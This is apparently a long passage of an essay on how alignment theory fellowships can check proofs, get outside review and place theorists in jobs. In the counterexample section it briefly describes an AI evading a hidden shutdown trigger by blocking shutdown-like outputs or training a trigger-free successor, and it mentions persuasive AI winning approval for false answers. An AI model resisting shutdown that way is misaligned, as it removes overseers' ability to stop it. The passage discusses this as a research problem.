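5. The checker picks another random number, say 3, and works out *P*(7, 3) from the formula. The answer is −11, which leaves remainder 90. The prover's polynomial gives 10, so the checker has caught the lie.

A prover who lies goes undetected with a probability of at most 2/101, about 2%, and we can make that as small as we like by using a larger prime than 101. With 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to count, but the conversation would take only 100 rounds.

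If "*x* or *y*" is replaced with "this AI will do what people want", the checker gets stuck at the first step because there is no formula to turn into a polynomial, and so there is nothing to compute at the last step either. Aaronson told Filan that these theorems get all their power from the fact that we can define what it means for White to win. He could never turn the idea into more than an analogy. In his later talk, he asked whether stating the claim mathematically isn't about 90% of the problem, though he still hopes this direction will yield something.

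A fellow who wants a theorem will be tempted to replace an undefined concept with something definable, such as "a human judge approves of the AI's answer". The proof may then contain no mistakes, but it will be about approval, and an AI system that is good at persuading people can win approval for false answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei faced a careful version of this problem when they proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should debate in front of a human judge. They proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE for a judge that is a fast and reliable algorithm. Further proofs would not show whether tired and persuadable people resemble that judge.

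A much smaller gap can still matter. Aaronson's watermark spreads its signal over sequences of five tokens (words or pieces of words), so it survives when an attacker changes or reorders part of the text. A student who asks for an essay in French and runs it through a translator leaves none of those sequences intact. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes a weaker attack than some students would use.

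A mentor can look for this kind of gap without knowing much of the mathematics. The mentor can find the first line of the proof that uses the formal definition of the thing we care about, replace the definition with the real thing, and check whether the line still makes sense. In the example above, step 1 stops making sense.

### Four checks for a mentor

The easiest check is to look for a counterexample, and the fellow should do this before anybody spends a month on a proof. The fellow tries the smallest cases, the extreme ones and a few random ones on a computer, then gives the claim to someone who would enjoy refuting it. This catches false claims and wrong constants. For example, in his post on the work with Dunbar, Aaronson says subtracting 1/√π from ReLU gives it a mean of zero. The right constant is 1/√(2π), and averaging ReLU over a million draws from a standard normal distribution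 would show the error in seconds.

Looking for counterexamples can also show that a theorem is about the wrong property. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued that someone can plant a secret trigger in certain neural networks that nobody could feasibly detect. Aaronson saw a possible use for safety, since people might hide a shutdown command that even the AI couldn't find. But the AI could get around the command without finding it, by adding a few lines of code that block any output resembling a shutdown, or by training a successor without the trigger. People want a trigger that an AI can't remove, at least not without damaging its own abilities, and Aaronson lists defining such a trigger as an open problem. Other researchers have since raised technical problems with the 2022 paper, so its proof and its relevance to safety each need separate work.

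Failing to find a counterexample proves little. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any whole number n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. C. Brian Haselgrove disproved this in 1958, but the smallest counterexample is above 900 million, so trying small cases would not have found one. The lack of a counterexample also doesn't show that a theorem is worth proving, because a true theorem can answer a pointless question.

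A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The author writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step, and a program tests whether each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Readers have to trust only a small part of the program. In December 2020 Scholze, the critic of Mochizuki's proof, asked for such a check on one of his own theorems because he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the part that worried him within about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. AI systems now write many formal proofs, so a fellow may be able to get one in days.

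Machine checking would have caught Voevodsky's mistake, but it can't catch a bad definition. A proof assistant would have accepted the flawed conjecture about tanh networks in the previous section as a well-formed statement. It will also accept a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. So the mentor should ask for the formal file to include an example that satisfies all the assumptions and another that ought to fail the definition and does. For a theorem about agents that allow people to shut them down, the first example would show that at least one such agent exists. Even with both examples, somebody has to read the definitions and think about them.

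Predictions help a fellow judge a definition, provided she writes them down before doing the mathematics. Before defining how useful an agent is, for example, she describes half a dozen agents in ordinary words and ranks them. One of them chooses with equal probability between a short run worth one coin and a long run worth a hundred. Most people would rank that agent near the bottom, but it gets the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' Usefulness measure. A fellow who had not written a ranking first might well persuade herself that the score was right. For claims about current models, she likewise writes down beforehand which result would make her give up the claim, and the mentor keeps the note.

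This check is limited because the fellow picks the cases, so her blind spots will affect them as well as the definition. Some claims also concern only systems far more capable than any that exist. For those, she can test the definition against her intuitions, which nobody can yet test.

The remaining question is whether the work is important, and the most useful check on that is a second mentor who holds a different view of alignment. This mentor should say separately whether the argument is sound, which premise they would deny first, and what would change if it were all true. Lamont reports that panellists singled out philosophers for being unable to explain why their research was significant, and a fellow who talks only to people inside one research agenda may never have to give that explanation. Aaronson's opinion of ARC's work shows why the answers should be kept separate. He told Filan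 that he would love to know how to formalise heuristic arguments whether or not it helped with alignment, but that Christiano had always seen a much stronger connection between that problem and alignment than he did.

Separate answers would also give a programme the evidence about competence that philosophy lacks. Suppose two mentors who disagree about alignment independently mark the same 20 pieces of work as competent or not. Each passes 80% of the pieces, and they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Two people who passed 80% at random would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, is then (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A figure that low would suggest that fellows are learning their own mentor's taste as much as a shared standard. Twenty pieces are too few to support a confident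 conclusion, but a large programme could collect several times as many in a year.

Two mentors can still both be wrong about a paper. If they trained in the same small community, work for the same programme and want its fellows to do well, they may both judge it competent when an outsider would find serious flaws in it.

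## Getting work reviewed by outsiders

Researchers usually find such an outsider by submitting the paper to a journal or conference, where an editor asks one or more referees to judge it. Referees haven't spent ten weeks getting used to the fellow's definitions, so they may question an assumption that she and her mentor no longer notice.

Outside review helps only if the referee catches errors that the mentor misses. Suppose a mentor catches 60% of the serious errors in a draft and a referee catches 50%. If they catch errors independently, 20% survive both readings. If the referee catches only errors that the mentor also catches, 40% survive, the same as without a referee.

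Published papers also show a student what strangers accept, and she knows that a stranger can't ask her in person what she meant by a lemma. If a journal accepts her paper, she has a credential that doesn't depend on her mentor's recommendation, which helps with funders and employers who don't know the mentor.

### Refereeing in mathematics and philosophy

An editor at a mathematics journal often first asks an expert for a quick opinion on whether the theorem, if true, is important enough for the journal. Papers that pass go to a referee, who is supposed to read the proof. The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and collected more than 100 referee reports to find out what this reading achieves. The editors valued it for adding some certainty that a paper posted online without review lacks, but they did not believe it guarantees that a paper is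 correct. Referees and authors sometimes disagreed about whether an argument had a serious gap. Mathematicians came to trust a result fully only after others had used it for some time.

Some conferences warn authors that referees may not read all of a proof. The *Submission instructions* for Algorithmic Learning Theory, a conference that might suit a fellow who has proved a regret bound, require authors to include all their proofs but add that reviewers may not read past page 12. Acceptance there is good evidence that the main idea made sense to an expert, but much weaker evidence that anyone checked a lemma on page 20.

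A mathematics journal commonly takes six months to a year to accept a paper, and leading journals can take much longer. Most of that time is waiting, because referees are usually unpaid and have their own research to do.

Philosophy journals usually hide the author's name from referees, and some hide it from editors too. The leading general journals accept roughly one submission in twenty, or fewer, and editors reject many papers without consulting a referee, so a good paper may need several attempts. If it has a one in four chance at each journal and each takes three months to decide, acceptance will take four submissions and a year on average. A doctoral student can begin another chapter while waiting.

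### Where alignment theorists got criticism before 2024

Alignment theorists could get comments within hours by posting on the Alignment Forum. The comments came from people who were already interested, which is often better than having an editor guess who might be interested. But a few popular posts got close attention while most got very little, and funders outside the community couldn't easily tell which posts had held up under careful reading.

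Machine-learning conferences offered referees and a recognised credential, but their reviewers often knew little about alignment and cared more about measurable progress on current systems. In a debate over an early proposal for an alignment journal, one researcher said that papers such as the one by Garrabrant and colleagues on unproved mathematical claims were very hard to publish at these conferences. Authors could improve their chances by choosing more conventional topics, a poor incentive for a field still looking for its basic concepts.

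The conferences also receive more submissions than their experienced referees can review. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled the committee that oversees review to 28,000 people. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing across academia. A theory fellow's referee may well be another student who works in a different part of AI.

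The most knowledgeable criticism was often private. Researchers shared drafts with people they knew and discussed them in margin comments. This can work very well for someone who knows the right people, but a newcomer usually doesn't. Later readers see the commenters' names in the acknowledgements but not their criticism.

### Two conferences try refereeing

ILIAD is a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment. About 120 people attended the first, in Berkeley in August and September 2024, and its organisers decided to publish a refereed volume. Their main worry was getting too few submissions, but they reported in a post, *Proceedings of ILIAD*, that they received enough and that the overall quality was good. However, publishing nine papers took more than eight months, and they thought it should take no more than two.

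The organisers asked every author to review two submissions, assigned at random. People often reviewed work outside their expertise as a result, and the organisers struggled to apply a consistent standard. Random assignment is fair to reviewers, but it loses most of the value of expert review in a field where one paper is about complexity theory and the next is about decision theory.

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, held in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper and its weaknesses. With an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, a paper cost around $850. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The difference could be due to the payments,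 which did not depend on those answers, or to the conference deadline.

The reviewer abstracts show what a fellow could get from the process. An anonymous reviewer called the theorem in Dunbar and Aaronson's accepted paper on random neural networks a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. That is fair and helpful for an undergraduate to hear, and a co-author may find it hard to say. The reviewer abstract also describes the paper's conjecture about tanh networks without mentioning an error in the conjecture's details that a single multiplication reveals, so the referees may well have missed it.

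Another abstract, by Daniel Herrmann, was about a paper in which Abram Demski proved that, under certain conditions, an agent following a particular decision theory has no reason to rewrite itself. Herrmann warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. He thought the paper's value lay in its attempt to define a fair decision problem, and he drew attention to its assumption that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. A student who reads a few reports like this learns how an expert distinguishes a proof from the reasons to care about it.

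### The Alignment Journal

Some of the same people then set up a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal. They had hoped to take the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, began inviting selected authors in September, and opened to everyone on 22 October (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). At that point its website listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total but had three, and two of the papers had none.

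One of the four papers extends a theorem that sufficiently general and near-optimal agents must contain a model of their world. The original theorem assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random, and the new paper drops both assumptions. This work is close to the project of the student who spent 13 weeks on goal-directed agents, so the journal seems to be attracting the kind of work that theory fellows attempt.

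The organisers hope that money will bring in reviewers. Their proposed scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, not counting appendices. An excellent review doubles that sum. Reviewers also get $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract, which the journal now calls a review summary. For a 20-page paper, the payments would be:

| | Standard review in three weeks | Excellent review in two weeks, with the abstract |
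|---|---|---|
| Base: $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Bonus for excellence | none | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | none | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

One excellent review and two standard ones would cost $2,700. That is about three times what ODYSSEY planned to spend, and close to the $3,000 per paper that the organisers consider reasonable. For a paper this long, the bonus for excellence is larger than any bonus for speed, so the pay scale rewards careful reading as long as the editor can recognise it. For a five-page note, excellence adds only $200, which a reviewer can also earn by finishing two weeks early.

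Some reviewers can't take the money, including most government employees and many foreign students on American visas. The organisers plan to let them direct it to a charity instead, but accept that this is a weaker incentive. They also say they will change or drop the payments if the effects are bad.

#### What readers and authors get

Most journals reduce several expert reports to a decision to accept or reject. The reviewer abstract is meant to preserve more of the reviewers' work. The instructions for ODYSSEY suggested 150 to 500 words on what a paper does, its strengths and weaknesses, and how it relates to earlier research. They also told reviewers to describe a fault instead of calling something weak, so that readers could judge it for themselves. Authors don't have to endorse what the reviewer wrote. They can ask for changes, and can withdraw the paper if they and the editors can't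 agree on the wording. Reviewers may sign the abstract or stay anonymous.

A signed abstract could help a newcomer more than the acceptance itself, because a funder who can't follow the paper can read what a named expert thought it contributed and what might be wrong with it. But only accepted papers get one. The journal also publicly lists submissions that pass an editor's first check, so if a listed paper never appears, anyone can infer that it was rejected or withdrawn. This is likely to hurt someone with one paper more than an established professor.

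#### What the editors want

To be accepted, a paper has to be correct, improve understanding of intelligent systems, and be valuable enough that some alignment researchers should read it now. The editors also ask that its main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. This rules out most evaluations of current models and suits theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments that are precise enough to be wrong. Editors can reject before review any position essay without a strong contribution and any survey that only summarises.

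They are keen to publish negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. A fellow who finds in week nine that a definition doesn't work may therefore have a publishable result, if she can show why a reasonable person would have tried the definition and what its failure rules out.

Speculative philosophy has a less certain place in the journal. When the organisers first announced the journal, a commenter asked whether it would take philosophy that was still unclear in the author's own mind but aimed at the most important questions. One organiser replied that a journal can review a subject well only if it has an editor who knows that subject, and that seeming even slightly lacking in rigour could hurt a new journal in a technical field. But he also saw no point in founding a journal that excluded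 the work that matters, and he suggested that somebody compile a list of papers as examples of good work of this kind.

The published scope includes decision theory and moral philosophy, and the political philosopher Seth Lazar is one of the eight senior editors. So an argument like Thornley's, with numbered premises and a conclusion that follows from them, should get serious consideration. An essay whose author is still working out what the question is probably won't, although a preparadigmatic field needs such essays. A mentor whose fellow is writing one should look for readers elsewhere and not push the fellow to be precise too early just to have something to submit.

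#### How independent are its referees?

A journal run by people from a small field can repeat the field's mistakes. Vanessa Kosoy is a senior editor, and Aaronson and Christiano are on the advisory board, so people who set many of the problems fellows work on also help run the journal. The journal's parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence, also runs the PIBBSS fellowship. The advisers don't normally handle papers, though one of them may take on handling complaints about editors. The organisers want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and anyone can volunteer to review a listed paper if an editor approves. Even so, a PIBBSS fellow who wants an outside opinion should ask for at least one referee with no connection to the programme, and could also try a mathematics or philosophy journal.

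### Does alignment need a journal?

People debating the earlier proposal raised several objections, most of which still apply to some degree. A new journal starts with little prestige and can even harm the people who publish in it. One participant had heard researchers dismiss a paper because it appeared in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence, which they regarded as a place for work that couldn't get published anywhere better. Another worried that a separate journal would cut alignment off further from the rest of AI research. A third thought that people often choose alignment topics because academia neglects them, which makes it hard for an academic-style journal to lend them prestige.

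The prospects look better now. One sceptic said that a journal might make sense once enough professors at leading universities worked on alignment to give it standing, and the journal's senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. The journal will also consider papers that substantially extend earlier conference papers, so authors can sometimes publish in both. But it is archival, so authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference afterwards. A fellow who submits there may get referees who understand the question, but she gives up the chance to list a better-known venue on her CV, and whether that is wise depends partly on who will read it.

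#### The objection that referees are little help

In the same debate, a researcher who had published several physics papers said that the only useful comment a referee had ever given them was about a typo in an equation. The other comments were about whether the paper deserved to be accepted. Another participant thought that referees mostly do quality control, and that people tend to make the comments that advance a field, such as "combine this with that", over coffee.

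There is plenty of evidence that ordinary refereeing is poor. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, cite studies showing that referees often disagree, miss major errors and give unhelpful feedback. They then compared AI-written reviews with reviews from their own service at Harvard, which pays experts well to comment on drafts. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, they had 134 human reviews of 124 papers and used a version of Claude Opus to write a rival to each review. When the pairs were judged by GPT-5.5, the AI review won every time. Three former journal editors looked at ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

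The judge in the larger comparison was an AI model and may have the same biases as the reviewer. The editors' judgments are better evidence, but they cover only ten pairs. The papers ranged from statistical analyses to qualitative studies, and a model that spots a weak sampling method won't necessarily spot a bad definition of agency. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, considers the claim provocative but overstated. He also raises the concern that the prompts given to an AI referee could fix in place whatever standards were dominant when someone wrote them. That concern applies strongly to alignment, and King and Worthington have a similar one about science becoming more uniform.

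A much larger trial gave a more mixed result. AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to the human ones for all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. The AI reviews cost less than $1 a paper and took under a day to produce. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated them above the human reviews on six of nine measures, including, by a wide margin, finding technical errors. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had raised concerns people would struggle to find, while 49% said it had missed things people would have found. Only 14% said the AI review changed their assessment. The AI reviews were weakest at judging whether a paper was new and important, although the models have improved since.

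Fellows can therefore get much of their technical criticism without a referee. Commercial services sell detailed AI reviews for $30 to $50 and produce them in about half an hour, and a fellow should probably get one before sending a draft to any person. These reviews leave little need for referees who mainly catch typos, and they strengthen the case for referees who can judge whether the fellow chose the right question and who will sign their judgment. Turner (2026) argues in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that AI reviews can improve papers, but that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and referees whom the editor trusts.

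The objection applies to much current refereeing, but a well-matched referee with time to read may still be useful. The Alignment Journal is trying to get more such referees through its payments and its choice of reviewers. It has not published any papers yet, so it is too early to tell whether this works.

### When the verdict reaches a fellow

A reviewer's report helps a fellow most if it arrives while she still has a mentor and some weeks to respond. The table is based on a 12-week fellowship, and its third column on a draft submitted at the end of week ten. The figures for the Alignment Journal and ODYSSEY are targets. The AAAI figure comes from its timetable for alignment papers, which were due on 1 August 2025 and got final decisions on 8 November.

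| Review | Time taken | Answer arrives | Latest submission for an answer by week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI review | Half an hour | Week 10 | Week 12 |
| Alignment Journal, referees' first reports | 4 weeks | Week 14 | Week 8 |
| ODYSSEY | 2 months | Week 19 | Week 3 |
| AAAI 2026, alignment papers | 14 weeks | Week 24 | 2 weeks before the start |
| First ILIAD volume | Over 8 months | After week 44 | Over 5 months before the start |
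| Mathematics journal | 6 to 12 months | Weeks 36 to 62 | 3 to 9 months before the start |

A fellow without an extension will almost never get a decision from human reviewers before the fellowship ends. A six-month extension runs to about week 38, which is long enough for AAAI's decision but not for the first ILIAD volume's. A 12-month extension runs to week 64, which is long enough for every decision in the table, though it leaves little time after one from a slow mathematics journal. For conferences, these times are best cases, because conferences usually take papers once a year and someone who finishes a draft a week after the deadline may wait another 51 weeks to submit it.

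Reviewers often respond first by asking for changes, and the second round can be slower. Turner and his colleagues revised a paper on AI in peer review in less than a week, then waited over six months because at least one referee was unavailable or had stopped responding. The Alignment Journal's organisers want to eventually get papers from submission to publication in about a month, but they expect to be slower at first.

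Without waiting for them, a programme could ask each theory fellow for an eight-page note in week six, when the research plan is due, and pay two outsiders to report on it within two weeks. At the journal's proposed rates, each report would cost $260 plus $200 for speed, so two would cost $920, about 5% of a MATS fellow's 12-week stipend. The fellow would have four weeks to act on the reports, and the referees could comment on her choice of problem before she has written a whole paper about it.

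This would supply the criticism and some of the standard, though a private report does not replace a publication. If written reports are hard to get, the programme could borrow an idea from the debate over the earlier journal and book two referees for a two-hour call, during which they read the note together, clear up each other's confusions and finish their comments. The fellow could also review a note by someone in another stream, because finding the weak step in a stranger's argument is good practice for finding it in her own. Her report should be in addition to those from outside referees, since the first ILIAD volume showed the problem with making authors rely on other submitters for reviews.

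## Providing jobs that reward theoretical work

A good report from an outside referee helps a fellow's career only if somebody hires theorists based on such reports. The job a researcher hopes for also affects which problem she picks. Suppose a doctoral student can spend two years either on a hard problem, with a 40% chance of an important result, or on three routine papers. She should write the papers if hiring committees count publications, but the hard problem may be the better choice if they read each candidate's best work closely, even though she will probably fail. A doctoral student also has until about her fifth year to impress a hiring committee, whereas a MATS fellow who wants an extension has about ten weeks to impress a reviewer.

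### What hiring committees look for

Philosophers have unusually good data on hiring because the Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis (APDA) project tracks people who earn doctorates in the subject. LaCroix (2026), in *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market*, found that APDA's survey respondents had published a median of one article when they graduated, while those with a permanent academic post had published a median of four by the time they got it. The average number at graduation showed no clear trend between 2014 and 2025, although many philosophers believe that expectations keep rising.

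In the comments on LaCroix's post, a professor at a research university wrote that their department wants one or two publications as proof that a candidate can publish, and then tries to judge only the quality of the ideas. Brian Weatherson commented that he had happily hired people who had no publications and had not yet finished the doctorate, but that he would worry about someone who still had no publications after two or three years in postdoctoral posts. So publishing slowly is much riskier for a postdoctoral researcher than for a doctoral student.

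Publications still matter during the doctorate. Graduates who took permanent academic posts had a median of two articles when they finished, compared with one for those in temporary posts and none for those who left academia. The programmes with the best placement records typically average only one to three articles per graduate, and LaCroix suggests that their reputation may substitute for publications. If so, some students can spend years on one problem because their programme is well regarded, not because hiring committees value depth.

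### The odds of a permanent post

New mathematicians rarely go straight into a permanent career. Multiplying the percentages in NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* gives about 5% as the share of people earning American doctorates in mathematics in 2024 who had a tenure-track post lined up. Such a post becomes permanent if the university is satisfied after some years. A postdoctoral post was the most common next step, but the NCSES tables for 2022 and 2023 show that it has become less common.

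| Plans of new doctors of mathematics | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral post or other training | 47.5% | 43.7% | 40.7% |
| Other job | 27.2% | 30.2% | 27.4% |
| Still looking for work or study | 23.1% | 23.9% | 29.6% |

The number of people with a postdoctoral place fell by a fifth, from about 414 in 2022 to about 330 in 2024, before the university cuts of 2025 and 2026.

Older figures suggest why permanent posts are hard to get. In 2016–17 the American Mathematical Society counted 1,957 new doctorates in the mathematical sciences, including statistics. Golbeck, Barr and Rose estimated in *Report on 2016–2017 Academic Recruitment, Hiring, and Attrition* that departments were trying to fill 976 tenure-track posts that year. New graduates competed for these with earlier graduates.

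Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences*, modelled what happens when posts open only as people leave. If *F* is the number of faculty, *a* the share who leave each year and *C* the number of candidates, the number of people hired is

*H* = min(*aF*, *C*).

If 3% of 10,000 faculty leave each year, there are 300 vacancies. The share of candidates who get a faculty job then falls from a half to a third when the number of candidates rises from 600 to 900. In the team's simulations, most of the surplus candidates accumulated in postdoctoral posts. The equations partly guarantee this result, because hires can never exceed departures, so the faculty can't grow. But the model is a useful reminder that training more theorists doesn't create jobs for them.

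Philosophers do better on the academic job market than one might expect. Jennings, in *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords*, reports on 6,314 people who graduated from 149 mostly English-language programmes between 2014 and 2024. About 40% had found a permanent academic post, 34% were in temporary ones and 17% worked outside academia. The share in permanent posts ranged from 17% at the University of Arkansas to 72% at the University of Southern California. Tenure-track posts and their equivalents account for 32% of outcomes since 2015 in Zhao's *Prestige, Career Paths, and Job Satisfaction Among Recent Philosophy PhDs*, which counts permanent lectureships separately. People who got a tenure-track post waited an average of 1.4 years after graduating.

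Philosophers who specialise in logic, epistemology, metaphysics or the philosophy of science are the most likely to be useful in agent foundations, and they have somewhat worse job prospects than other philosophers. According to Daily Nous' *Placement & AOS*, recent graduates in these fields are less likely to have permanent posts than those in ethics, political philosophy and the history of philosophy. An alignment employer might therefore recruit good people from the more useful fields without having to outbid a university.

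So the doctorate gives students a reasonable chance of a job and a fairly clear idea of how to earn it. That seems to be enough for many people. About 85% of the philosophers who answered APDA's question about careers preferred academic work, and most must have known they might not get it. Not getting an academic job may also be less painful than students fear, since Zhao found no significant difference in job satisfaction between philosophers inside and outside academia.

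### Fewer doctoral places

Universities are admitting fewer students to this kind of training. Vedomosti's *Что значит уменьшение количества новых аспирантов в США на 15%* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post report, says that 55 leading American universities admitted 15% fewer graduate students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, while applications rose by 3%. An application's chance of success therefore fell by about 17%. Administrators blamed cuts and delays to research grants, visa restrictions and a higher tax on endowments. The figures cover all subjects. For mathematics, D'Agostino's *It Is a Small Math Program* (2026) reports that Dartmouth College, which is trying to cut $50 million from its spending, will admit no doctoral students in the subject next year.

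Fewer doctoral students now should mean fewer candidates for academic jobs in the early 2030s, but this won't help those candidates much if universities respond to the same shortage of money by hiring fewer professors. Meanwhile, alignment fellowships may attract some of the people doctoral programmes turn away. They could be very able, but they won't have had the years of slow training that a short fellowship can build on.

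Young mathematicians are also worried about AI. In a survey by doctoral students at MIT, 76.3% of respondents expected academic posts to become harder to get, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate the figure. Still, the prospect of a job can encourage patience only while students believe in it, so this pessimism could push them towards quick results even if hiring committees change nothing.

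### Who pays alignment theorists

A mathematician whom one department rejects can apply to a few hundred others, but an alignment theorist has far fewer possible employers, most of them small. One is ARC, which mostly hires people after a trial visit. Another is CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which works on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Timaeus and Simplex, which MATS lists among the organisations its alumni helped to found, combine theory with experiments. Timaeus studies how structure forms in a network during training, and Simplex studies how a network represents the process that produced its data.

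Each of these organisations has its own agenda, so a theorist who has spent two years learning infra-Bayesianism at one may have little to offer another. An employer can also change direction. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in 2020, hoping to join MIRI's agent foundations team, would have graduated after the team had left MIRI.

Universities employ some alignment theorists too, including Aaronson's group at Austin, and outside grants increasingly pay for their work. The largest recent source is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. Governments, charities and AI companies have since raised the total available to £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. In the first round, UK AISI received over 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 of them, or at most 7.5% of all applications.

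The first 60 projects presumably get less than £450,000 each on average, because that would use up the whole £27 million and UK AISI planned a second round. How much of the money supports theorists is also unclear. Of the three projects that UK AISI describes in detail, one uses the economics of incentives and information to study the control of AI, one develops a more predictable method of training and one builds a safer kind of AI system. Professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford lead the first two. They already have secure jobs, so a grant is more likely to give a newcomer a few years as their student or postdoctoral researcher than a post of her own.

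#### What MATS's 80% can't tell a theorist

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. This is its own count, of people who had already chosen the field when they applied, and it doesn't report theorists separately. If theorists were 10% of alumni, the overall figure could be 80% with none of them working in the field and about 89% of the others doing so, or with all of them working in it and about 78% of the others.

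The figure also counts a theorist who gave up theory to test AI models for a company. That may be a good outcome for her and for AI safety. But a newcomer deciding whether to specialise in theory needs to know how many theory fellows are still paid to do theory two years later, and how long their contracts last. MATS keeps in touch with its alumni, so it could probably find out with a short survey.

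### Does money follow visible results?

AFFINE's organisers argue that funding and status in the field steer newcomers away from foundations, because both favour work whose value a funder or employer can see quickly without deep expertise. So people who might have done useful foundational work settle for smaller problems they can make progress on sooner.

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) describes how this could happen without anybody wanting it to. Alice and Bob, two imaginary newcomers, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, realises that she doesn't know how to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob chooses debate between AI systems and gets some modest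 results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but it is very hard to tell whether it will matter. After enough rounds of funding, the field is full of people like Bob.

Wentworth accepts that this would happen even if Bob's problem were the right one to work on. So the story can't show that the field has chosen badly, though he believes that for other reasons. It also isn't obvious that Alice should have stayed. With a longer grant, she might have spent three more years without making progress. A doctoral supervisor could have given her a smaller piece of the problem. If she could explain why her attempts failed, the Alignment Journal would now consider a paper on that.

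Money is only part of Wentworth's explanation. He thinks many people glimpse the hardest part of a problem, see no way to start, and turn to something easier before they have really thought about it. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, who in his experience do see ways to start, and let them form a community of their own. He has tried training others and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, better jobs would help mainly by attracting people who already have that background.

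Other forum members disagree about how much of this to accept. One reviewer argued that what Wentworth criticises is often a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. Another found insight in his account of how people turn away from hard problems, but thought that people can do excellent alignment research by following a well-developed curiosity, without working directly on the central problem.

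*Why I funded PIBBSS* offers better evidence for the claim about funding. In it, Ryan Kidd of MATS explains that he gave PIBBSS $25,000 because the speculative research it supports might prove critical if alignment turns out to be very hard. But he also admits that he didn't really know how to evaluate this research and would rather defer to experts. He adds that the large funders had been moving away from agent foundations and towards applied research. Less sympathetic donors will probably fund something else if even a supporter who works in the field finds this research hard to judge.

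### The case for hiring experimenters

Employers can reasonably answer that they need people who can run experiments. In a 2024 study of what AI safety teams were looking for, MATS called people who design, run and improve experiments Iterators, and people who bridge exploratory theory and experiment Connectors. As Kidd summarises the findings, Connectors were in little demand on the job market and often took years to develop. The few who succeeded had an outsized influence and usually built organisations around themselves. A theorist of this kind may therefore have to create her own job, which requires skill at raising money as well as at theory.

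Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024, gave a reason for the low demand other than impatient funders. After two years she wasn't entirely happy with what its researchers had produced. She had seen many theoretical projects that looked compelling but never led to anything useful, because the researchers had no way to tell what to do next or whether they were making progress. She still wanted ambitious theory, but tied to experiments that could correct it. Employers take a risk on a theorist if they can't tell whether slow work is progressing or stuck, and the risk is greater if the theorist can't tell either.

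A commenter, Adam Scholl, asked whether Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work as depending on quick feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's research director, replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industry of their day. Both have a point. Carnot had steam engines to think about when he worked out the limits of heat engines, and Shannon worked at Bell Labs, a telephone company's research lab. But Shannon also spent years on his theory of communication before publishing it in 1948, and Bell Labs kept paying him. Alignment theorists have plenty of AI systems to think about, but they mostly lack employers who will pay them through years of theoretical work before they publish it.

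At the time of the 2024 study, MATS offered ten weeks with an optional four-month extension, although Kidd thought that Connectors ideally needed 12 to 24 months. MATS's longest extension now gives a fellow about 15 months. Since then, the Alignment Project has started funding mathematicians and economists on a large scale, and AI systems have become much better at coding and technical mathematics.

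This could make employers less interested in people whose main skill is running experiments designed by others. It could also make them more interested, because a team whose AI agents run ten times as many experiments needs people to check them. Repeating the 2024 interviews would be an inexpensive way to find out, and the answer would matter to anyone choosing between theory and engineering based on the old results.

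### How long to commit the money

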